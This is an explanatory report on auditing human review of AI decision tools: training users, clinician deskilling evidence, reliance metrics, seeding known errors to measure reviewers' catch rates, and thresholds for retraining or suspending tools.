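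*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) compared students who took an AI literacy workshop with students who didn't. All of them used a language model for a science task and could accept or replace prompts that the researchers suggested. The workshop students accepted 15.5 percentage points fewer of the suggested prompts. The difference appeared mainly with vague prompts, though the study couldn't establish that it was larger for those than for clear ones. The workshop students also judged more accurately whether the model's answers were correct. This is evidence of better judgement as well as more caution, but a school-type task is very different from work in a hospital or a benefits office.

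Job expertise may protect people from following wrong AI advice more than knowledge of AI does. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 radiology residents on written breast-imaging cases. The more advanced residents had far lower odds of following wrong AI advice than the beginners (odds ratio 0.09), but the sample was so small that the size of the effect is very uncertain.

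### Practice on cases with known answers

Onboarding is a short session before first use in which people learn when to rely on a tool. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), participants made predictions on examples chosen to reveal the AI's strengths and weaknesses, and got feedback on each prediction. Only about half of them worked out where the AI went wrong, but those who did performed better.

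*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), a later experiment, found that the benefit of onboarding, which teaches users when to rely on the AI, depends on the task. On road images, people and the AI were each right about 79% of the time alone, but people using the AI were right 77.2% of the time. Onboarding raised accuracy by 5.4%. On exam questions, where the AI was about 20 points better than people, users reached around 75% with or without onboarding. One explanation is that when the tool is much better than its user, following it nearly always works, so users gain little from learning when not to. Repeating the onboarding advice during the task made people slower but no more accurate.

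Some medical providers already offer similar training. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the vendor gave 22 mammogram readers a ten-minute video and 100 cases that showed the AI's decision, the correct answer and the location of any cancer. All 22 took the training, so the study can't show how much it helped.

These sessions give users the right answer straight away, which daily work rarely does. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people who learned the correct answer after each piece of advice adjusted their reliance to the model's accuracy within a few rounds. The paper warns that such feedback may be rare in real life, because people usually ask about things they don't know and may wait a long time to find out whether the advice was good. In the heart-sound experiment, where doctors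 got no feedback, few noticed that the AI was failing. An employer can provide this feedback by training people on old cases with known outcomes.

Trainers also have to decide how many AI errors to include. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiographers and students trusted an imperfect AI less after working with it, and the researchers recommend such exposure. Lower trust doesn't necessarily mean better judgement. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people used an AI that made errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of the diagrams it drew. The more errors people saw, the less they used it. Errors on easy diagrams reduced their use of the AI no more than errors on hard ones, although an error on an easy task might seem a stronger warning.

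If a tool is wrong in 5% of cases but half the training cases contain errors, users may learn to reject good advice. But 100 training cases at the true rate would include only about five errors, perhaps too few for users to recognise a pattern. A reasonable compromise is to start users on a set with many errors, tell them it is unrepresentative, and finish with a set at the tool's real error rate.

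### Literacy, trust and confidence

Trust in AI doesn't simply rise or fall with knowledge of it. In the nine-country aircraft experiment, people with a little knowledge of AI leaned towards over-reliance, while those with the least experience were slightly averse to its advice. A very short course could turn reluctant users into over-trusting ones, but this is only a possibility, because the experiment compared different people at one time and didn't train anyone.

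AI literacy may reduce one kind of overconfidence while making AI more attractive. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) surveyed about 380 students at an American university. Students who depended more on language models felt more capable, but this link was weaker among those with higher AI literacy. AI-literate students who used the models heavily were also more likely to believe that the models made their writing more original. Both effects were tiny, each explaining less than 1% of the variation, and the students rated themselves.

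Self-ratings are a poor measure of AI literacy. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, found that people's ratings of their own AI literacy did not match their results on objective measures. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes experiments in which ChatGPT improved people's scores on logical reasoning, but they overestimated how well they had done with its help. If a course ends by asking trainees how confident they feel about using AI, they could therefore report high confidence even if they still can't spot its errors.

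### Losing the skill to check

A user who can no longer do a task unaided has trouble judging advice about it. A doctor who has forgotten what a slightly raised growth in the bowel looks like can't tell whether the software has missed one. AI literacy training doesn't replace that knowledge, which users might lose as they use AI.

The best-known evidence is a study that Budzyń and colleagues published in August 2025. It covered 19 endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, at four centres in Poland. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist. The centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and the researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 procedures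 before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Critics have offered other explanations. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. He also doubts that someone with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may only have changed their habits. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the patients differed between the two periods, and that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths didn't fall significantly.

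Another possible problem is how doctors chose patients for AI. After the change, 734 of the 1,382 patients had a colonoscopy with AI. If doctors tended to use it for the patients most likely to have adenomas, they would have found fewer adenomas in the remaining 648 even if nobody's skill had changed.

A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth) at least 5 millimetres across.

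| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly after AI. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times as high afterwards (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12), so a drop as large as the Polish one (0.69) is unlikely.

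This isn't an exact replication, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the software, so they may never have relied on it. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. By then, the inexperienced group had well over a year of extra practice, which could have hidden a loss.

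Other colonoscopy research is mixed but mildly reassuring. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six endoscopists, found that those who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which the Norwegian paper discusses, found no decline in unaided detection. Budzyń and colleagues call their own work hypothesis-generating. They also warn that if using AI weakens doctors' unaided work, trials comparing AI-assisted with unaided colonoscopy will exaggerate the benefit of AI.

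Laboratory studies suggest that how people use AI matters. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles asked for more help when it cost them less, and those who asked for help did worse once it was no longer available. This may be partly because weaker solvers asked more often. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that feedback on how people were using an assistant made them hand over less of the thinking, but they did no better at the task afterwards than people who had never had AI.

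One precaution against deskilling is to practise regularly without the tool. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, recommend switching the AI off for periods of routine work or simulation, and measuring performance with and without it separately. They argue that doctors who practise one part of a task less may put the effort into another, which is harmless as long as the hospital preserves the skills it needs when the AI fails. Simulation seems the better choice where AI clearly helps patients, since no patient then has to go without it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* also proposes periodic cases without AI, and warns that clinicians tend to get most support on their hardest cases. A hospital that only compared heavy and light users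 could therefore mistake the effect of harder cases for harm caused by the tool.

### From better training to a better tool

A trained user might also improve the tool by noticing faults that others miss and describing them in enough detail for someone to fix them. This depends on a series of steps, and researchers have measured only some of them.

| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Training helps users judge outputs | Students after a workshop, and onboarding on some tasks | Measured, but hardly at all in professionals |
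| Users then recognise a pattern in the errors | About half did in the 2021 onboarding experiment | Measured in the laboratory |
| They report it, with the details an engineer needs | No trial comparing reports from trained and untrained users | Assumed |
| The provider finds the cause and repairs it | Individual cases, such as the rebuilt AI Consult in Kenya | Documented, but seldom measured |
| People decide better with the repaired tool | Few studies separate the effect of user feedback | Mostly assumed |

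Even if training works, its effect on reports may be small. In the earlier example of a ward with 40 faulty outputs a month, staff noticed half of them and reported one in ten of those, which gave two reports. If training raised the share they noticed to three-quarters, the hospital would get three reports. If a shorter form led staff to report three in ten, the hospital would get six reports without training and nine with it. A hospital that wants more reports should probably shorten the form first. Training may still improve what the reports contain, which the hospital could test by teaching report-writing on half its wards and counting the reports an engineer can use.

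### A plan for a ward doctor

This plan, which nobody has tested as a whole, is for a doctor about to start using the ward alert. It draws on *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, which recommends that clinicians assess the patient first, look for contradictions, practise with deliberately wrong AI advice and pause when the output conflicts with the patient's condition. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* suggests discussing practice cases with a teacher afterwards.

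| When | What she does | Time | What she should be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before her first shift | Reads one page on the alert's purpose, limits and local accuracy, and works out what it means for two patients | 20 minutes | Explain why an alert matters less for a patient she put at 2% than for one at 40% |
| The same day | Judges 40 past cases, sees whether there was an alert, revises her estimate and learns what happened | 80 minutes | Name the fact that made her follow or reject an alert |
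| First week | Handles a simulated patient whose condition contradicts the alert, then discusses it with a senior colleague | 30 minutes | Stop and repeat the readings before acting |
| First week | Reports a fault from one of the practice cases | 10 minutes | Give enough detail for an engineer to find it |
| Every month | Judges ten past cases without the alert and gets the answers | 20 minutes | Judge patients as well as she did before she had the alert |
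| After an update | Learns what changed and tries ten new cases | 25 minutes | Say which of her old checks no longer apply |

The initial training takes two hours and 20 minutes and uses 40 cases. Twenty should have alerts, and nine of those alerts should be correct, which is close to the real rate. Only about one in 40 patients without an alert deteriorates, so the hospital should include four missed cases among the other 20 and tell the trainee that it has added them.

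Forty cases are too few to grade one doctor reliably, but the hospital can pool results across doctors. If 60 new doctors start in a year, it could choose 30 at random to do the practice cases before their first shift and have the rest do them a month later. Just before the second group begins the practice cases, all 60 would judge the same new set of cases, some with wrong alerts. The second group, still untrained, would provide the comparison that the trials in Pakistan lacked.

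## Auditing whether human review works

An employer can give users training, time and authority and still not know whether they catch the tool's errors. Most employers know the acceptance rate, the share of outputs that users accept, but it is a poor guide. Suppose four loan officers each review 200 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 180 are right. Because there are only two possible answers, an officer who rejects a wrong recommendation reaches the right one.

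| Officer | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Acceptance rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 170 of 180 | 10 of 20 | 90% | 90% |
| Ben | 178 of 180 | 2 of 20 | 90% | 98% |
| Carla, who accepts everything | 180 of 180 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 90% |
| Dev, who rejects 20 at random | 162 of 180 | 18 of 20 | 90% | 82% |

Ana, Ben and Dev have the same acceptance rate, but Ben corrects 18 of the 20 errors, while Dev makes the results worse than if he had accepted every output. Ana corrects ten errors but spoils ten good recommendations, so she is no more accurate than Carla, who just clicks accept. If a manager tried to prevent rubber-stamping by telling everyone to override at least 10% of outputs, Dev would meet the target even though his overrides reduce accuracy.

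Carla's 90% is what Peh and colleagues call the AI floor, the success rate of someone who simply passes on the AI's answer. They worked it out for job tests in which candidates may use AI, but it also applies to audits. In their model, what an examiner can learn about a person from each case is multiplied by 1 − (floor ÷ the person's success rate). For Ben that is 1 − (0.90 ÷ 0.98), or about 0.08, so an auditor learns only about 8% as much about his ability from an ordinary case as from one where copying never works. The floor also changes with every update, so if a new version is right 95% of the time, Carla's accuracy rises to 95% although she has done nothing differently.

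Surveys don't reliably measure how much reviewers rely on an AI tool. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people's own accounts of how much they relied on the AI explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice.

### Measures of appropriate reliance

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) defines relative AI reliance as how often users switch to correct advice after a wrong first answer, and relative self-reliance as how often they keep a correct first answer when the advice is wrong. The study of 46 physicians measured both rates.

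Suppose a fifth officer, Ella, writes down her own answer in each of the 200 cases before she sees the tool's recommendation. She and the tool are both right in 150 cases and both wrong in 4. In 30 cases only the tool is right, and she switches in 24 of them. In 16 cases only she is right, and she keeps her answer in 12. The table includes the switch fraction and accuracy after disagreement, as *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines them.

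| Measure | Calculation | Ella's result | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Final decisions that match the tool ÷ all decisions | 182 of 200 (91%) | Outputs, final decisions |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the tool's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 28 of 46 (61%) | First answers, outputs, final decisions |
| Over-reliance | Wrong outputs accepted ÷ wrong outputs | 8 of 20 (40%) | Outputs, final decisions, correct answers |
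| Under-reliance | Right outputs rejected ÷ right outputs | 6 of 180 (3%) | Outputs, final decisions, correct answers |
| Accuracy after disagreement | Correct final decisions ÷ initial disagreements | 36 of 46 (78%) | All four |
| Relative AI reliance | Switches to a right output ÷ cases where only the tool was right | 24 of 30 (80%) | All four |
| Relative self-reliance | Right first answers kept ÷ cases where only she was right | 12 of 16 (75%) | All four |

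An auditor needs the correct answers to judge whether Ella's reliance on the tool was appropriate, and also needs the answers she gave before seeing its outputs. Without those first answers, the auditor would count eight wrong outputs that she accepted and might blame the tool's influence for all of them. She had already made the same mistake by herself in four of those cases, and the tool misled her in the other four.

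Researchers haven't agreed on standard measures. Raees and Papangelis found 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Ten used overall rates of over- and under-reliance, ten used the measures from Schemmer and colleagues, and two measured whether the tool's influence on the user was helpful or harmful. Twenty of the 22 tested novices, so an employer has little basis for deciding what score a competent caseworker or doctor should reach.

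Auditors should report results for right and wrong outputs separately, whichever measures they choose. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2 to 4 percentage points. Yet people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (38%) as without them (40%). Anyone who saw only the overall gain might have thought the explanations helped people catch errors.

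Reviewers need to record their own answer before seeing the output in only a small random sample of cases. For software that drafts a doctor's notes from a recorded consultation, *Beyond Time Saved* suggests that doctors write a brief version of about 1 note in 20 before they read the draft. This exposes omissions that are easy to miss when reading only the draft. As with labels for retraining, the correct answers should come from an outcome or from an expert who hasn't seen the output.

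### Planting known errors

If a tool is wrong in 2% of cases, a reviewer will see only about 20 errors in 1,000 cases, and someone must check all 1,000 to identify them. Auditors can avoid both problems by seeding errors, which means placing known wrong outputs among real ones. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) recommends this where natural errors are too rare. Software testers already plant faults in programs for a similar purpose. Seeded errors also help show whether a reviewer is just copying the tool, because copying gives the right answer in 98% of ordinary cases but fails on every seeded error.

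Choosing good test errors is hard. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on ten psychology papers containing 100 planted errors, drawn from a list of 62 types. The researchers' first errors were too basic, and the AI models spotted them immediately. To make better ones, the researchers had to delete text from the papers as well as insert mistakes. The equivalent in a hospital would be to remove a justified alert. An audit that plants only false alerts measures errors of commission but not errors of omission.

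Faults that users have reported are a good source of realistic errors to plant. The auditor should ask a competent colleague to find each planted error from the information reviewers normally have. If the colleague can't, the audit would be testing reviewers on something impossible. Gan and Gan point out that an audit's result applies only to the kinds of error planted, so a caseworker who catches every mistaken identity may still miss out-of-date payroll records.

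A benefits agency could run the test like this:

1. Two experts verify the right answer in each case. The auditor then changes the tool's output and leaves the claimant's record alone.
2. The agency tells staff that planted errors will appear, but not when or where.
3. The software holds every letter, payment change or other consequence of a planted output.
4. As soon as the reviewer commits to a decision, the software tells her about the planted error and restores the correct output. If she accepted the error, it cancels her decision.
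5. Someone outside the team keeps the list of planted errors. At the end of each day she confirms that none remains in a live file or in the data for retraining the tool.

Planting errors in live cases is too risky for a sepsis alert, where a delay of a few minutes could hurt the patient. A doctor who has read a false "low risk" might also still have it in mind when seeing the next patient. Hospitals should plant these errors in old or simulated cases instead, even though doctors may be more careful when they know no patient is waiting.

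### Reading the result

A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 planted errors has a catch rate of 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 39% to 78%. Even a reviewer who catches all 20 could have a true rate of 84%. If ten reviewers each saw 20 planted errors and together caught 120 of the 200, the interval for the group would be about 53% to 67%, or wider if some reviewers are much better than others. With one planted error per 100 cases, a reviewer who handles 40 cases a day needs 50 working days to see 20 errors. This kind of audit can therefore give a useful estimate for a team within a few months, but its results are an unreliable basis for appraising individual reviewers.

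The auditor also needs to count the right outputs that reviewers reject, since someone who rejects everything will catch every planted error. Gan and Gan combine the two rates in a standard measure of how well a person tells wrong outputs from right ones:

d′ = z(share of wrong outputs rejected) − z(share of right outputs rejected)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, with 50% at zero. Dev rejects 10% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones, so his d′ is 0 and he has shown no ability to tell them apart. Ana rejects 50% of wrong outputs and 5.6% of right ones, which gives a d′ of 1.6. Ben rejects 90% and 1.1%, which gives 3.6. Ana therefore has some ability to spot errors, although her accuracy is no better than Carla's. But when only one output in ten is wrong, a reviewer with a d′ of 1.6 can reach only about 91% accuracy, even with the best possible threshold for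 rejecting outputs, so telling Ana to be more or less cautious would gain the bank very little.

In an example where people detect half the errors, Gan and Gan calculate that testing 100 cases with errors and 100 without gives d′ a standard error of about 0.25. Using 400 cases without errors reduces it to 0.16. They also recommend testing the same people without the tool, and scoring the tool alone on the same cases. If people using the tool do worse than expected from the two separate scores, either they and the tool rely on overlapping evidence or they are deferring to the tool. Retesting the tool alone on recent cases can reveal a decline in its performance that users haven't noticed.

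An auditor can also use the catch rate to estimate how many real errors get through. Suppose reviewers corrected 30 real errors last month and catch 60% of planted ones. There were probably about 50 real errors, so about 20 reached claimants. If the interval for the catch rate is 39% to 78%, between 8 and 47 could have got through. The estimate assumes that the planted errors were as hard to spot as the real ones. If they were easier, more real errors got through than estimated.

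### False guns in real suitcases

Airports have used planted errors for more than twenty years. In threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The picture appears only on the screener's screen, so missing it endangers nobody. Once she raises the alarm or lets the bag through, she learns that the picture was a test and whether she caught it. If she raises the alarm when the software has inserted nothing, staff search the bag.

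Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) examined whether airports could assess individual screeners by their results on projected threat images. They strongly recommended pooling each screener's results until there were enough to analyse, and using a large library of images that represents the real threats. They also advised allowing for the difficulty of each image, because a knife seen edge-on in a crowded bag is much harder to find than one lying flat in an empty bag. Their work concerns how to measure screeners fairly, not whether the projected images make them better at finding real weapons.

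One objection is that planted threats are far more common than real ones, and people are better at finding common things. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searching for tools in cluttered pictures missed about 7% of them when half the pictures contained one, but about 30% when only 1 picture in 100 did. A screener who sees a false gun every hour may therefore catch a larger share of them than she would of real guns at a checkpoint without planted threats. This is partly an advantage for the airport, since the false guns may keep her alert to real ones, but it means the auditor's measured catch rate holds only while the planting continues.

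Projected images can also look slightly artificial, and experienced staff may come to recognise the library's images. Their scores would then rise without any improvement in their search for real threats. Someone who finds a real problem may also take it for a test and not report it. Airports deal with this by having screeners respond the same way to both, and an office could have staff use its ordinary override button for planted and real errors.

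Threat image projection is a precedent for planting errors safely during real work, but a benefits agency can't use its results to predict its own catch rate. In the basic version of the airport test, a screener searches a picture herself, whereas a caseworker has to contradict a recommendation that is already on the screen. A person could be good at the first task and poor at the second.

### Two standards for success

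Even reviewers who catch most planted errors may reject so many good outputs that the tool would do better alone. Schlicker and colleagues argue that anyone relying on human oversight should define success clearly. They offer two possible standards: the person and the tool together must do better than the tool alone, or they must do no worse than the person would without it.

The hotel and bird figures in this table come from the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. The loan figures are invented.

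| Task | Person alone | Tool alone | Together | Better than the tool? | No worse than the person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | Yes | Yes |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | No | Yes |
| Approving loans | 85% | 70% | 78% | Yes | No |

The bank would make better decisions if it switched the tool off, but a manager who compared the loan officers only with the tool would miss this, because the officers raise its accuracy by 8 points. With the hotel reviews, people using the AI are 14 points more accurate than people working alone, but 4 points less accurate than the AI alone. In the heart-sound experiment, doctors using the AI did worse than the AI alone when it was working well, and worse than they did unaided when it was failing.

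The two standards suit different decisions. An employer deciding whether to keep the reviewer should compare the reviewer and tool together with the tool alone, while one deciding whether to keep the tool should compare the pair with unaided people. The employer should choose the standard before seeing the results, because a pair will often pass only one, and a manager can pick whichever makes the project look good.

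Scoring the tool alone is simple once the correct answers are known. Measuring how people do without the tool requires hiding its output in a random share of cases, as the child-protection experiment did with its risk scores. If people are right about 85% of the time both with and without the output, 400 cases in each group are enough to estimate the difference to within about 5 percentage points. Estimating it to within 2 points takes about 2,450 cases in each group. A finding of "no worse" therefore needs a margin that the employer sets in advance, such as 2 points, and a small audit can't establish it.

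Overall accuracy gives every error the same weight. A hospital might accept ten unnecessary blood tests to avoid one missed case of sepsis, so it should weight errors by the harm they cause before applying either standard. It should also check results separately for different groups of patients, since a reviewer and tool together can pass on average but not for older patients.

Neither standard covers what happens when the tool stops working. Gan and Gan simulate an organisation that decides how much to spend on staff practice. With a mediocre automated checker, people and checker together detect 86.8% of errors, and people still detect 75.0% when the checker first fails. With an excellent one, the organisation detects 99.3% and sees no reason to pay for routine practice, so detection drops to 21.5% when the checker fails. These figures come from a model with invented costs, and real staff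 may keep their skills better or worse. Still, an audit that tests people only with the tool would rate the second organisation higher. The American nuclear industry requires regular practice. To keep active status, reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter, and they take an operating test every year.

### How often anyone checks after launch

There is little published evidence that organisations keep checking human review after launch. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all the studies had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after deployment. The short article doesn't name the review, so readers can't check how it chose the studies or what it counted as a formal mechanism.

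The article's headline also goes further than that finding. Finding none in 12 is good evidence that researchers seldom document oversight, but much weaker evidence that hospitals don't do it. A hospital may have a weekly meeting about its sepsis alert that no paper about the algorithm mentions. *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a review of how clinical staff take part in building and evaluating such tools, found that studies report this involvement inconsistently and selectively.

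Other sources suggest that the gap is real, though not total. El Arab and colleagues conclude that direct evidence from tools in live use is limited and comes mostly from high-income settings and disproportionately from radiology. They searched only for peer-reviewed studies, so they would have missed hospitals' internal reports. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review centred on the United States, reports that 47.4% of hospitals did not assess their tools' accuracy and 51.4% had no protocol for assessing bias. Hussein and colleagues report that two-thirds of hospitals check accuracy, a higher share than in the review, perhaps because they counted different hospitals. All these figures concern checks on the tool, and a hospital could do every one of those checks without finding out whether its doctors notice when the tool is wrong.

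Some organisations do study clinicians and AI together. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes an English hospital trust that studied disagreements between clinicians and AI while it was introducing software to detect fractures. Disagreements are an easy place to start because an expert needs to settle only those cases. But they leave out fractures that both the clinician and the software missed, as well as cases where the doctor deferred to the software.

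### When to retrain, redesign, suspend or stop

An audit is worth doing only if someone has decided beforehand how to respond to a bad result. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends that departments define warning and stop thresholds, which trigger an investigation, a supervised update or, when safety is at risk, temporary suspension. The table shows how a benefits agency might set its own thresholds. The numbers are illustrative, and no study has established the right ones.

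| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Some reviewers catch under 80% of planted errors, with or without the tool, while colleagues catch more | Retrain those reviewers on the errors they miss |
| Most reviewers catch 80% without the tool but fewer with it | Change the interface, for example by asking for their answer first, and check that they have enough time |
| The tool's accuracy falls 5 points below its level at launch | Investigate within a week |
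| It falls 10 points, or reviewers do worse with the tool than without it | Suspend the tool and return to manual work |
| Over 2,000 cases, reviewers introduce as many errors as they correct | Redesign the review step or end it |

Comparison with unaided work distinguishes the first two rows. Redesigning the screen won't help people who can't find an error even without the tool, and more training probably won't help people who find it easily until a recommendation appears.

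Before choosing either remedy, the agency should check that overrides take effect. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep the appearance of human control while weakening actual control. It recommends examining the quality of overrides, how often staff escalate cases, and whether reviewers could change outcomes. An auditor could follow 20 overrides to the end of the process. If a supervisor or another computer system reversed 15 of them, the reviewers may still be doing their job well.

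When a result is near the target, chance may explain the gap. For a reviewer who caught 12 of 20 planted errors, the whole confidence interval lies below a target of 80%, so retraining is reasonable. If the target were 70%, the interval would include it, and the agency should plant more errors before drawing a conclusion. Suspending the tool is a different decision, because waiting for certainty may do more harm than a needless pause. An agency that can safely return to manual work for a week should do so on a strong suspicion, but a hospital with nobody left to read the scans may have to keep using a doubtful tool with extra checks.

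The team that introduced a tool may be reluctant to suspend it. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* proposes that hospitals approve important clinical AI only for a set period and on stated conditions, with a new review after any material change. A named person or body outside the team, such as a safety office or a patients' group, should control at least one trigger for review. Reviewers can continue, modify, restrict, suspend or withdraw the approval.

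Ending human review needs the most evidence. Ana corrected ten errors and introduced ten, for no net gain in accuracy, but 200 cases are too few to show that her review doesn't help. The 95% interval for her effect on accuracy runs from about 4 percentage points worse to 4 better. With 2,000 cases in the same proportions, the interval would be about 1.4 points either way, and the bank could reasonably conclude that her review of every file adds little. It might then have her read only the kinds of application where the audit showed that she improves on the tool.

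The bank would be letting the software decide the remaining files, so it would have to follow the UK or EU rules on automated decisions. Ana would still have work on those files, because someone has to check a random sample for errors and hear the appeals.
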